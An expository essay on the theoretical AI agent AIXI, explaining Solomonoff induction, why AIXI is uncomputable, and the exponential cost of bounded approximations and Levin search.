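# Why AIXI-like universal agents are computationally infeasible

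## What AIXI is and how it chooses an action

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that starts with no knowledge of its surroundings, learns from experience, and acts to collect as much reward as it can. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000, under the name AIξ, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. It is still the standard theoretical model of an ideal general-purpose learner. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), describes the framework around it as the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence. The definition fits on one line and uses only sums, maxima and the lengths of computer programs. No physical computer could run it, because the sums and maxima range over every program that could be producing the agent's experience and every future that could follow from its actions.

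If computation were unlimited, as Hutter (2003) supposes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, perfect chess would be trivial, because the rules determine what a perfect move is and a machine could check every possibility. Driving a car or surviving in nature would still not be trivial, because nobody has written down exactly what the problem is. AIXI is a proposed statement of that problem. It defines which action would be best but ignores how much computation finding that action takes.

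### The agent and its environment

In cycle k, the agent outputs an action a_k, and the environment then returns a percept e_k, made up of an observation (a camera image, say) and a numerical reward r_k. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far, and AIXI uses the whole of it. Each cycle has a finite number A of possible actions and a finite number E of possible percepts. The agent's task is to maximise the sum of the rewards from the present cycle k to some last cycle m. The horizon, h = m − k + 1, is the number of cycles over which it plans.

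The agent maximises the sum of its rewards because maximising only the next one can lead to poor choices. In chess, the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move in between, so an agent that maximised only its next reward would have no reason to prefer one opening move to another. Hutter remarks that such an agent would still play very bad chess if it received points for the pieces on the board.

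Formally, the agent and its environment are two machines. Each writes on a tape that the other reads, and each has working memory that the other cannot inspect. The agent therefore knows its environment only through its percepts and has to guess at the mechanism that produces them.

### Every environment as a program

AIXI treats any program as a possible environment, and the universal Turing machine makes "any program" precise. A Turing machine is an idealised computer: a finite set of rules for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape. A universal one can imitate all the others. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) defines a machine U as universal if for every Turing machine T there is some prefix p, in effect an interpreter for T, such that U running p followed by x gives the same output as T running x. Once U is fixed, anything a computer can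 do corresponds to some string of bits fed to U. An environment takes in actions and gives out percepts, and if its behaviour is computable, some program q for U reproduces it. AIXI can therefore consider every computable environment by considering every program for U, and these programs can be listed in order of length.

The list covers random environments, because a program can include the results of coin tosses in its own text. A noisy environment therefore amounts to a weighted mixture of deterministic ones. The list would not cover physics that no Turing machine could simulate. Genewein and colleagues call the assumption that no such physics exists widely accepted, though not undisputed, and cite Roger Penrose's ideas about consciousness as an exception.

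Infinitely many programs fit any finite history, so the agent needs a way of weighting them. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed to derive the probability of a sequence from the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine print it. In the modern form a program of l bits has weight 2^-l, and the Solomonoff prior of some data x is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x:

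```
ξ(x) = Σ_{p : U(p) begins with x} 2^-l(p)
```

The weight 2^-l is the probability of producing a particular l-bit program by tossing a fair coin for each bit, so ξ(x) is the probability that a universal machine fed with coin tosses prints output starting with x. The sum leaves out any program that extends another program in it, which keeps the total from exceeding 1. In an example from Sunehag and Hutter, the code 0 stands for a carrot, 10 for an apple and 11 for an orange, so the carrot has probability 1/2 and each fruit has 1/4. With a three-letter alphabet and one letter for each item, each would have probability 1/3. The weights therefore depend on the coding, which is determined by the choice of U.

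Suppose the data consist of 16 bits, the pair 01 repeated eight times. One program of 20 bits prints 01 forever, and another of 30 bits prints 01 eight times and then only 1s. (These lengths are invented; real ones depend on U.) Both programs fit the data perfectly, but their weights are 2^-20 and 2^-30, a ratio of 1,024 to 1. If they were the only candidates, the probability that the next bit is 0 would be 1,024/1,025, about 99.9%. However, there are many long programs, and their weights add up. With fifty different 30-bit programs that all break the pattern at the seventeenth bit, the probability of a 0 drops to 1,024/1,074, about 95%. If the next bit is a 1, the 20-bit program is eliminated, and the probabilities of the remaining programs are scaled up to sum to 1, keeping the same ratios to one another.

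Solomonoff induction is prediction by this procedure, and it learns only by deleting programs that the data contradict. It needs little data. Solomonoff gave few rigorous results in 1964 and proved convergence in 1978; Hutter derives a simple version for sequences without noise. The error at each step is 1 minus the probability that the predictor gave to the symbol that came next. If the shortest program for the sequence has K bits, the squares of these errors add up to at most (ln 2)/2 × K, or about 0.35 K, over the entire infinite sequence. For a 20-bit program the total stays below 7, so the predictor can give the correct next bit a probability under one half at most 27 times. This bound does not limit the computation needed for each prediction.

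### The equation

Solomonoff's predictor watches a sequence that it cannot affect. An agent's actions change what it will see, and here Hutter combined two existing theories. Decision theory already had a formula for the best action in an environment whose probabilities the agent knows. Hutter kept the formula, extended the Solomonoff prior to programs that take actions as input, and put it in the place of the unknown true probabilities. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the result as follows, here with e for each pair of observation and reward:

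```
a_k = argmax_{a_k} Σ_{e_k} ... max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} [r_k + ... + r_m] Σ_{q : U(q, a_1..a_m) = e_1..e_m} 2^-l(q)
```

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The innermost sum runs over the programs q that output exactly the percepts e_1 to e_m when given the actions a_1 to a_m. The percepts before cycle k have already happened, so programs that contradict them contribute nothing. The percepts from cycle k onward are hypothetical and describe one possible future. The sum of 2^-l(q) over the programs that produce this future is its weight, which the formula multiplies by the future's total reward in the square brackets.

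The rest of the line combines the futures. The sum over e_m averages over what might come back in the last cycle, and the maximum over a_m picks the best last action given everything that would have happened by then. The same two steps repeat for each earlier cycle, back to the present, where "argmax" returns the best action instead of its value. This alternation of averaging and maximising is called expectimax. Strictly, one should divide the weights by their total over all the programs that fit the history, but that would scale every action's value by the same factor and leave the choice unchanged.

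To see why the order matters, suppose two programs survive, with lengths of 10 and 11 bits and therefore probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. The agent can choose L or R. L always gives a reward of 4 in both programs. R gives 0 in the 10-bit program and 9 in the 11-bit program.

With a horizon of one cycle, L is worth 4 and R is worth 9 × 1/3 = 3, so the agent chooses L. With a horizon of two, starting with L yields 4 and no new information, so the agent does L again for a total of 8. If it starts with R, then with probability 2/3 it receives 0, deletes the 11-bit program and switches to L, for a total of 4. With probability 1/3 it receives 9, deletes the 10-bit program and does R again, for a total of 18. The average is 8⅔, so R is now the better first action. An agent that had to fix both actions in advance could do no better than L twice, for 8. The extra 2/3 comes from choosing the second action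 after seeing the first percept, which is what a maximum placed inside a sum expresses. AIXI has no added bonus for curiosity. It explores, as Genewein and colleagues also stress, when it expects the information to increase its total reward within its horizon.

### The sense in which AIXI is optimal

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI more compactly as the optimal policy in the mixture of all the environments under consideration, where a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every history. AIXI is therefore optimal almost by definition, in the sense that it achieves the highest prior-weighted average of expected reward over all computable environments.

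AIXI does not achieve the highest reward in every computable environment. The 2003 article gives a counterexample with two environments in which the first action decides everything. In one, action 1 leads to a reward of 1 in every cycle (heaven) and action 0 leads to a reward of 0 in every cycle (hell). In the other, the two actions are swapped. Any agent, including AIXI, must choose before it has received a percept, so whichever action it picks, it will get no reward in any cycle in one of the two environments. *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2005), the book that set out the full theory, describes an agent that "behaves optimally in any computable environment", but the counterexample rules out a literal reading of that phrase.

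The average also depends on the weights, and so on the choice of U. This is a minor problem for prediction: if a 100-bit interpreter translates between two universal machines, switching from one to the other adds at most 100 bits to the shortest program, and so at most about 35 to the error bound above. AIXI has no such guarantee. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, pick an arbitrary computable policy and build a prior that gives a large weight to one peculiar environment, which behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. While the agent follows the policy, its percepts are the same as they would be in the normal environment, so it never gets evidence against the peculiar one. If value ranges from 0 to 1, this prior can be set so that AIXI follows the policy whenever the policy's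 expected value is above, say, 0.01.

Leike and Hutter also prove that every policy is Pareto optimal over the computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. The earlier theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal therefore doesn't distinguish it from other policies. Their universal machines are contrived, and a natural choice of U might avoid the problems they cause, but nobody has found a convincing criterion for what counts as natural. These results concern whether AIXI is the right ideal and have little bearing on how hard it is to run, since the equation has the same sums and maxima under every U.

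### Exponential growth and powers of two

AIXI is uncomputable because no general procedure can tell which programs would ever produce a given output. The amount of computation needed can be measured only for versions of AIXI that limit program length, running time and horizon, and the important question is how fast it rises as those limits do. A quantity grows polynomially in n if it follows a fixed power, such as n^3. It grows exponentially if n is in the exponent, as in 2^n, so that each increase of one in n multiplies it by the same factor. The number of bit strings of length n grows exponentially because each added bit doubles it, although the difference from polynomial growth is easy to miss when n is small.

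| n | n^3 | 2^n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | about 1.3 × 10^30 |
| 400 | 64,000,000 | about 2.6 × 10^120 |

Program lengths lead to powers of 2, but physicists use powers of 10, so comparing the two requires a conversion. The first row of the table shows that 2^10 is about 10^3. Since 10^120 is (10^3)^40, it is about 2^400. The exponent is actually 398.6, or 399 when rounded, because 2^10 is 1,024 and the extra 24 compounds over forty factors. Multiplying an exponent of 10 by 3.32 gives a more precise exponent of 2. Other bases convert in the same way: 4^n is 2^(2n), and 1,000^n is about 2^(10n).

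A faster computer helps much more with polynomial growth than with exponential growth. If a task takes n^3 steps, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle an n ten times as large in the same time. If the task takes 2^n steps, that computer can only increase n by about 10, and one a trillion times as fast can increase it by about 40.

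## Uncomputable, approachable in the limit, or only too slow

People who call AIXI uncomputable often conflate three claims: no program computes AIXI's actions, no program converges to them however long it runs, and programs for its bounded variants exist but take too long. A computation is infeasible, rather than uncomputable, if it is possible in principle but needs more operations or memory than physics makes available. Faster hardware does not help with an uncomputable task. Infeasibility depends on the size of the problem and the method, so a task that is infeasible by brute force may become feasible with a better algorithm.

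Genewein and colleagues call AIXI's uncomputability the "big crux" of the framework, and it also affects the framework's measure of intelligence. The uncomputability begins with the Solomonoff prior.

### Why no program can finish the Solomonoff sum

Computing ξ(x) requires finding every program whose output begins with x and adding up their weights. The programs can't be run one after another, because the first might run forever, so the procedure interleaves them, running one step of the first program, then one more step of the first and one of the second, and so on. Every program eventually gets as many steps as it needs. Each time a program's output reaches x, the procedure adds 2^-l to a running total, where l is the program's length. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains that this total never falls and converges to ξ(x).

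Nobody can tell how far the total still has to rise. Suppose that after a million steps, programs with a combined weight of 0.10 have printed x, programs with a weight of 0.60 have printed something that contradicts x, and the remaining 0.30 have printed nothing. ξ(x) then lies between 0.10 and 0.40. With more running time, some of the silent programs will print x or contradict it, but those stuck in a silent loop will stay undecided forever, so the gap between the two bounds never closes. To close it, one would have to distinguish the stuck programs from the slow ones that will eventually print x.

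That is a form of the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. Suppose a program H could take the text of any program and correctly output whether it ever stops. Then someone could write a program D that applies H to D's own text, loops forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". Either way H is wrong about D, so H cannot exist. A test for whether a program ever prints x cannot exist either, because it would solve the halting problem. Any program can be modified to suppress its original output and print x only when it stops, so the modified program prints x if and only if the original stops.

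Restricting the sum to programs of at most l bits does not by itself make it computable. There are then finitely many programs, so after some finite time, every one that will ever print x has done so. But no program can compute an upper bound on that time for every l and x, because waiting that long would again solve the halting problem. A computable version also needs a time limit, and it will ignore any program that prints x only after that limit.

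Prediction is harder still, because the probability that the next bit is 1 is a ratio, ξ(x1)/ξ(x). Both sums rise as the search goes on, so the ratio can move in either direction. Take again the 16 bits that repeat 01 eight times. After a thousand steps, a search might have found only a 20-bit program that continues with 0, giving 0 a probability of 1. After a trillion steps, a 19-bit program finishes printing the same 16 bits and continues with 1. It has twice the weight, so the probability of a 0 falls to 1/3. If an even slower 17-bit program then continues with 0, the probability rises to 9/11, or 82%. Leike and Hutter prove that a program can converge to this conditional probability but cannot approach it steadily from below. Neth (2022) points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that, in practice, the next estimate may be worse than the last.

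Solomonoff's predictions can also be proved uncomputable without using the halting problem. If a program could compute them, another program could call it at every step and print whichever bit it rated less likely. The predictor would give each of these bits a probability of at most 1/2, and so give the first t bits a probability of at most 2^-t. But the program printing the sequence has a fixed length, say 1,000 bits, so the Solomonoff prior gives any initial stretch of the sequence a probability of at least 2^-1,000. These two bounds contradict each other once t reaches 1,001.

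Leike and Hutter (2015) apply the same idea to the agent in *On the Computability of AIXI*. Suppose a program computed AIXI's policy. One could then build an environment that runs this program alongside the agent, gives reward 0 as long as the agent does what the program would do, and gives reward 1 in every cycle from the first deviation onwards. This environment is computable, so AIXI's prior gives it some positive weight w. While AIXI follows the policy, it receives no reward and learns to expect none, until the value it expects from continuing falls below w. Deviating is worth at least w, so AIXI deviates, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its policy. The argument works for every choice of universal machine.

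When the last cycle m is fixed and there are finitely many actions and percepts, AIXI's policy is computable. There are then finitely many possible histories, so some program contains a table listing AIXI's action for each one. For finite lifetimes, the theorem rules out only a general method that takes m and returns the policy.

### Degrees of uncomputability

Logicians sort uncomputable questions into the arithmetical hierarchy. A question's level depends on how many times "there is" and "for every" alternate before a condition that a program can check. "Program p stops" means that there is a step at which p stops, so waiting can confirm that p stops but not that it never will. "Program p stops on every input" means that for every input there is such a step, and waiting cannot confirm either answer. Each further alternation leads to harder questions, which would remain undecidable even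 with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers every question on the level below.

A question is limit-computable if a program can revise its guess until it settles on the right answer, even if it never signals that it has done so. The halting problem is an example. A program can run p, answering "no" at first and changing to "yes" if p stops. The answer changes at most once and ends up correct, but someone who reads "no" cannot tell whether it is final. Leike and Hutter show that limit-computable questions are the highest in the hierarchy that an ordinary Turing machine can answer, even by approximation.

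*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes limit-computable quantities from "estimable" ones, which a program can approximate to any precision set in advance. The Solomonoff prior is not estimable, unlike π, which a program can compute to fifty digits that are known to be correct.

By default, AIXI is not even limit computable, for two reasons: actions may tie, and the horizon may be infinite.

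### Ties between actions

Suppose an agent has two buttons. Button B gives a reward of 1 in every cycle. Button A gives a reward of 1 in every cycle if a program p stops on input i, and 0 otherwise. The number i is hidden from the agent, and is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on.

If p stops on every input, the two buttons are worth exactly the same. If p fails to stop only on input 40, A is worth 2^-40 less, about one part in a trillion. An agent that always chooses the better button, and chooses A when they are equal, will choose A exactly when p stops on every input. No ordinary program can determine whether p does, even in the limit. This example simplifies a construction in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017).

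Pressing B is optimal whatever p does, so the agent gains nothing from all this. The difficulty arises because the agent must detect ties to apply a fixed tie-breaking rule. A rule that prefers B would have the same problem with the buttons swapped. Dropping the rule and following the current estimates doesn't help either. If both actions are worth 0.5, the estimates might be 0.4998 for A and 0.4999 for B at one point, then 0.49996 and 0.49995 later, and the recommendation could keep changing forever.

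The remedy is to accept an action that is slightly worse than the best. An ε-optimal policy always has a value within ε of the optimum. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the program changes its recommendation only when another action's estimated value is more than 0.005 higher. Eventually all the estimates are within 0.001 of the true values. After that, the program switches from A to B only if B is truly better by more than 0.003. It then can't switch back, so with two actions at most one more switch can occur. The final choice is at most 0.007 worse than the best. Such losses could add up over many cycles, so the agent has to use smaller margins later on. Leike and Hutter show that ε can shrink towards 0 at any computable rate.

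### Infinite horizons

With a fixed last cycle, the margin is enough to make AIXI limit computable. Hutter's 2005 book also defines a version with no last cycle, in which later rewards count for less so that the total stays finite. This definition is flawed because it counts rewards only in futures that go on forever, while some programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing percepts at some point, as if the world had ended.

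Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while the other gives 0.01 and the environment continues forever without further reward. An agent that follows the 2005 definition chooses the second action. To make such choices, it must determine whether an environment will produce a percept in every future cycle, which is a "for every ... there is" question like the one about p. For some universal machines, no program converges even to an ε-optimal policy under this definition.

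Leike and Hutter replace it with a recursive definition that counts every reward the agent receives, even if the world later ends. Rewards are non-negative, so extending the horizon never lowers the total, and a program can again approach it from below. With this change and the margin for ties, there is a limit-computable, ε-optimal AIXI with an infinite horizon. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines other ways of valuing futures that may end, some of which a program can approach from below, but finds that this does not directly improve on Leike and Hutter's result.

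The 2017 article's abstract states without qualification that AIXI is not limit computable, but its theorems prove this only for the older definition with specially chosen universal machines. Under the recursive definition, the button argument applies to one contrived environment, whereas AIXI averages over all environments. Leike and Hutter prove that exact AIXI under this definition is uncomputable and at most one level above limit computable. Their proofs leave open whether it is limit computable.

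The ε-optimal version is still uncomputable, at least for some universal machines. In one construction, the agent chooses between an action that gives reward 1/2 forever and one that gives reward 1 forever if a certain search succeeds and otherwise leads to the end of the world. The two actions differ so much in value that any policy within 1/9 of the optimum must be right about whether the search succeeds. So although a program for the ε-optimal agent always has a current recommendation, an agent that must act by a deadline cannot tell whether that recommendation is final.

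### A finite universe

If an agent knows its environment, the environment never ends, and both the environment and the weights on later rewards are computable, then an ε-optimal policy is computable in the ordinary sense. The uncomputability therefore comes from the class of environments that AIXI considers, and a smaller class might avoid it. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) develops his 2014 proposal to use such a class. Citing an estimate by the physicist Seth Lloyd, he argues that an agent doesn't need models with unlimited memory, because physics limits how much information the visible universe can hold.

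Hibbard calls his models finite stochastic loop programs. Each has a fixed amount of memory and a source of random numbers. It cannot use recursion, and it must fix how many times each loop will repeat before starting it. These limits ensure that the program finishes its work for each cycle and produces a percept.

The agent then looks for the single model q that best explains its history, the one that maximizes 2^-l(q) times the probability q gives to the percepts so far. For example, if q produces a 1 with probability 0.8 and a 0 with probability 0.2, regardless of the actions, it gives the percepts 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128.

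The best model is computable, even though there are infinitely many candidates. One candidate is a lookup table that lists the percepts that have occurred. If the table is n bits long, it scores 2^-n, because it gives those percepts a probability of 1. Any program longer than n bits scores less, since no probability exceeds 1. The agent therefore only has to test the programs of up to n bits, each of which finishes.

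This proof does not depend on the size of the universe, and it would still work if the bound on memory were a billion times larger or different for every program. The physical argument justifies leaving out models with unlimited memory, but the agent is computable because every loop ends and the lookup table cuts off the search. Hibbard also considers keeping the sum over all the models in the class. An agent could not compute that infinite sum exactly, but it could approximate it to any precision chosen in advance, which is impossible for Solomonoff's sum.

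Using only the best model can reduce an agent's reward. In the earlier example with actions L and R, an agent that plans with only the likelier program expects no reward from R. It therefore chooses L twice, for a total reward of 8 instead of an average of 8⅔, and never learns whether R would have given a reward.

The time the search takes is a much larger problem. Suppose the history contains 1,000 bits of percepts and the lookup table needs another 100 bits for its instructions. The agent then has up to 2^1,100, or about 10^331, programs to test. At a trillion programs per second, this would take more than 10^300 times the present age of the universe. Each incompressible bit of new experience doubles the work. Individual tests can also be slow, since a program a few lines long can contain ten nested loops of a thousand repetitions each, which take 10^30 steps to run. Hibbard acknowledges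 that the search is exponential in the length of the history and that no agent inside a finite universe could carry it out.

The halting problem also becomes decidable when memory is finite. A deterministic machine with n bits of memory, including its internal state, has only 2^n possible configurations. If it has not stopped after 2^n steps, it has repeated a configuration and will never stop, so waiting that long settles whether it halts. With 400 bits, enough for fifty characters of text, the wait can be as long as 2^400 steps, or about 10^120.

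### Whether uncomputability rules out approximation

Given enough time, a program can compute any computable quantity to any precision, with a known error, so slowness is only a practical barrier. Uncomputability is a fundamental barrier, but it does not always rule out approximation. The Solomonoff prior and ε-optimal AIXI are both uncomputable, yet programs can approach them in the limit, without any guarantee of how close the current estimate is. Uncomputability rules out convergence only for quantities above the limit-computable level.

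Slowness can also rule out useful approximation. Suppose one button gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 1 if at least one 400-bit key opens a certain lock and 0 if none does. The agent can study the lock only by simulating it on one key at a time. The better choice is computable, but to guarantee a result within 0.2 of the best expected value, the agent must, in the worst case, try a large share of about 10^120 keys, and giving up after a trillion would leave it with almost no information about whether any key works.

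Neth has a better argument for treating uncomputability as special. The trick of always printing the less likely bit, which goes back to Hilary Putnam in 1963, works against every computable predictor, so each of them gives probability zero to some computable sequence. For instance, a predictor that treats every bit as a fair coin toss never learns to expect a 0, however many zeros it sees in a row. Solomonoff's predictor gives every computable sequence a positive probability, but no computable approximation to it can. Different approximations can also give probability zero to different sequences. Any two Solomonoff priors almost surely come to agree as data accumulate, whatever universal machines they use, but Neth shows that two computable approximations may not, and can even move towards maximal disagreement as they see the same evidence.

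A predictor that gives weight to every program of up to l bits, running for up to t steps per prediction, will learn any sequence that one of those programs prints. It can fail only on sequences that require a longer or slower program. If l and t could be very large, hardly anything in the universe could generate such sequences. These failures are serious only if l and t have to be small, which depends on how much computation it takes to run all the programs within those limits.

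## The cost of testing every program

In his 2003 article, Hutter fixes both limits and counts the steps. His time-bounded mixture contains every program of at most l bits that finishes within t steps:

```
ξ_tl(e_1..e_k) = Σ_{ρ : length(ρ) ≤ l, time(ρ) ≤ t} 2^-length(ρ) × ρ(e_1..e_k)
```

Here ρ is a program that takes the actions so far and computes the probability of the percepts e_1 to e_k. A program that treats each bit as a fair coin toss gives any ten bits a probability of 2^-10, and one that describes a deterministic world gives them a probability of 1 or 0. The programs in AIXI's equation print the percepts instead of computing their probability, but this hardly changes the count. The time limit makes the mixture computable, and as l and t grow, the mixture approaches the unlimited one.

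### Counting the steps

Brute force means examining every candidate in turn, without using any structure in the problem to skip some. The candidates here are all the strings of 1 to l bits. There are 2^(l+1) − 2 of these, or about 2^l, ignoring a factor of 2.

The procedure has to run each program many times because the values an arbitrary program outputs for the E possible next percepts need not add up to 1. To turn these values into probabilities, the procedure evaluates the program for each of the E possible percepts in each of the k cycles so far, which takes E·k runs. Each run takes at most t steps, so computing the mixture at cycle k takes on the order of E·k·2^l·t steps.

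If E = 2, k = 1,000, t = 1,000 and l = 20, the total is about 2 × 10^12 steps, which a computer performing a trillion steps per second finishes in two seconds. Raising l to 100 increases the total to 2.5 × 10^36 steps, which would take the same computer almost six million times the present age of the universe.

The factor k arises because every program starts again from the first percept in every cycle. Hutter remarks that probably no practically interesting system works this way. Saving each program's memory between cycles would avoid the restarts, but it would require storing 2^l memories. For l = 100, even one bit per program would add up to about 10^30 bits. Planning multiplies the amount of computation by another factor, which grows exponentially with the horizon.

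Hutter assumes that t can be of reasonable size and calls the factor 2^l "unreasonably large". The table shows how large it is. The last column is based on a hypothetical computer that tests a trillion programs per second.

| l | Same length as text | 2^l | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 or 3 characters | about 10^6 | a millionth of a second |
| 100 | 12 characters | 1.3 × 10^30 | 40 billion years |
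| 400 | 50 characters | 2.6 × 10^120 | 8 × 10^100 years |
| 8,000 (one kilobyte) | 1,000 characters | 1.7 × 10^2,408 | 5 × 10^2,388 years |

Whether these numbers matter depends on how long the interesting programs are. Chess gives some idea. In the early 1980s David Horne wrote 1K ZX Chess for a home computer with one kilobyte of memory. It fits most of the rules and a weak computer opponent into 672 bytes, or 5,376 bits. An agent searching for this program by brute force would have about 10^1,618 candidates. In 2015 Olivier Poudade got a chess program down to 487 bytes, which leaves about 10^1,173. Still shorter programs may exist, since nobody can compute the minimum. But chess is a very simple environment, and a program that predicted the images from a camera in a busy street would surely be much longer.

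The laws of physics are short, but a program that used them to predict everything in the street would also have to specify where everything is at the start, and it would be extremely slow. Hutter mentions the chemistry of biomolecules as an environment that is hard to calculate. Often a task has both a short, slow program and a long, fast one, so an agent with a smaller l may need a larger t.

### Few mistakes, many programs

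The mixture needs surprisingly little data to pick the right program out of such a list. Suppose a deterministic program of K bits, within the limits, generates the data. Like the full Solomonoff prior, the mixture then gives any initial stretch of the data a probability of at least 2^-K. This probability is the product of the probabilities the mixture gave to each bit, so it falls by more than half whenever the mixture gives the correct next bit a probability below one half. Since it can never fall below 2^-K, this happens fewer than K times, however long the data go on. For a 20-bit program that means at most 19 times, which improves on the bound of 27 obtained earlier from the squared errors.

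The total error has a similar limit. If p is the probability assigned to the correct bit, the error 1 − p is never more than −ln p, and the sum of the −ln p terms is at most K ln 2, or about 0.69 K. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) states this bound for the full Solomonoff prior, up to an additive constant. For an environment whose program is as long as Horne's chess program, the total error is at most about 3,700.

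Each extra bit in the true program adds 0.69 to the bound on the errors and doubles the number of programs to test. This asymmetry depends little on Turing machines. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a two-line proof of a bound for any weighted list of predictors. The proof uses logarithmic loss, which is −log p for each outcome to which a predictor gave probability p. On every sequence, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any predictor on the list by at most −log of that predictor's weight. With N equally weighted predictors, the excess is at most log₂ N bits.

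Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, suggests mixing the forecasts of 1,000 commercial stock-market programs. If just one of them is close to the truth, he writes, you should still get rich, even if you don't know which one it is. Computing the mixture would take 1,000 times the work of running one program, which is worthwhile because its loss would exceed that of the best program by at most 10 bits. With 2^5,376 predictors, the excess loss is still at most 5,376 bits, but nobody can run that many. The excess loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but the work grows with the number itself, unless the candidates have so much in common that one calculation serves for many of them, as in context tree weighting.

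Hutter regards the separation of data efficiency from computing time as one of the key insights of his theory, and illustrates it with RSA encryption. Anyone can encrypt a message with a public number n, the product of two large primes, but decrypting it requires the primes. The rule "find the prime factors of n, then decrypt" takes only a short program, so AIXI would need little information to learn it. But factoring a large n requires a long computing time t, so a search limited to fast programs would miss the rule.

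The claim that few data suffice is also limited because K is the length of a program for the entire sequence. Suppose the agent only wants to tell black-and-white films from colour films. The rule is simple, but a program that also generated the films would be enormous, so the bound of 0.69 K would be almost useless. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove bounds that depend on the rule alone. If a K-bit program classifies each item within a fixed time limit, the squared errors add up to at most roughly K^3, ignoring logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the time limit. For arbitrary computable patterns inside otherwise unpredictable data, their bound grows exponentially with K, and they don't know whether a polynomial bound holds. Learning a single regularity in complicated data could therefore take many more observations than the simple bound suggests.

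### Why evidence does not shorten the search

Discarding programs that contradict the data reduces the computation needed in later cycles, but the agent must first run every program at least once. Suppose there are 2^100 deterministic programs of 100 bits, and each new bit of data refutes half of those that remain. The agent runs 2^100 programs in the first cycle, 2^99 in the second, 2^98 in the third, and so on. Hardly any candidates are left after 100 bits of data, but the first cycle alone takes at least as many runs as all the later cycles combined.

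Elimination helps Hutter's mixture even less, because a program that computes probabilities drops out only if it gave probability 0 to something that happened. A program that treats every bit as a fair coin toss never does this, so the agent has to keep running it forever, even as its weight shrinks.

Some machines allow many programs to be ruled out at once. Suppose a machine reads a program bit by bit, only as needed, and prints a wrong output after the first 30 bits. Then every program that begins with those 30 bits is wrong, so one test rules out 2^70 programs of 100 bits. This works only for programs that print something early. A machine normally has to read all the rules in a chess program before it can output a legal move, so a wrong move rules out that one program and gives little information about similar ones.

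It is easy to test a proposed program by running it for t steps and comparing its output with the data, but hard to know which program to propose. The Minimum Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity problem is to decide whether any program of at most s bits prints a given string within t steps. Brute force solves it by trying all programs up to that length. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys what an efficient algorithm for this problem would imply for learning.

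### The choice of reference machine

These program lengths depend on the universal machine U. If a program is c bits longer on one machine than on another, the bound on total error rises by 0.69 c, while the number of programs to test before reaching that program rises by a factor of 2^c. Adding a 100-bit interpreter is only a minor problem for prediction, but it multiplies the search work by about 10^30.

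The size of the search also depends on the programming language's alphabet. A 50-character program takes 400 bits at 8 bits per character. If the language uses only 32 different characters, 5 bits per character are enough, and the same program takes 250 bits. Searching all 250-bit strings takes about 10^45 times less computation than searching all 400-bit strings, but it is still infeasible.

Choosing a universal machine U to suit the environment could in principle make the search trivial, but this amounts to giving the agent prior knowledge, which it was supposed to start without. Someone could design a machine on which the single bit 0 stands for Horne's chess program, and the agent would find the program at once. More generally, as Sterkenburg points out, the complexity of a particular sequence can differ by any amount between two machines. But the designer has to know about chess beforehand,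 and a machine that gives the chess program a short code makes other programs longer, because there are only so many short strings.

### Levin's search

Brute force with fixed limits also requires choosing l and t in advance. If t is too small, the agent misses the right program, and if t is too large, it wastes most of its time on programs stuck in loops. Leonid Levin published a method that avoids this problem in 1973. He recalls in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (Levin, 2022) that his mentor Andrei Kolmogorov was not impressed and found the idea too abstract.

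Levin's search runs all programs in parallel and gives each l-bit program a fraction 2^-l of the total time. It applies to problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number. If an l-bit program produces a solution, and running the program and checking its output take T steps in total, the search finds a solution within 2^l × T steps. It needs no advance knowledge of l or T.

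One can organise the search in phases. Phase i runs every program of length l ≤ i bits for 2^(i−l) steps. There are 2^l programs of length l, so each length takes 2^i steps and the whole phase takes i × 2^i. A 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps succeeds in phase 30, when it gets 2^10 = 1,024 steps. Phases 1 to 30 take about 6 × 10^10 steps in total, whereas brute force with cautious limits of 30 bits and a million steps per program could take 2 × 10^15.

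A 10-bit program that needs a million steps would also succeed in phase 30. Adding one bit to a program's length l delays its success by one phase, as does doubling its running time T. Levin therefore measures the difficulty of finding a solution by the smallest value of l + log2 T, which he calls Kt. The search is optimal in the sense that no other algorithm for such a problem can be faster by more than a constant factor, however large the instances become. The constant is 2^l for a competing algorithm of length l, which is about 10^1,618 for an algorithm of 5,376 bits.

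Levin doubts that such constants have to be enormous. But he argues that each bit the reference machine wastes doubles the search time, so the machine must be very economical. He suspects that human brains contain such a machine, since people largely agree on what is neat and what is cumbersome, and they prove theorems evolution never prepared them for. He admits that this is "just a feeling". People also learn from each other and from earlier problems, so their success is weak evidence that a search from scratch could be fast.

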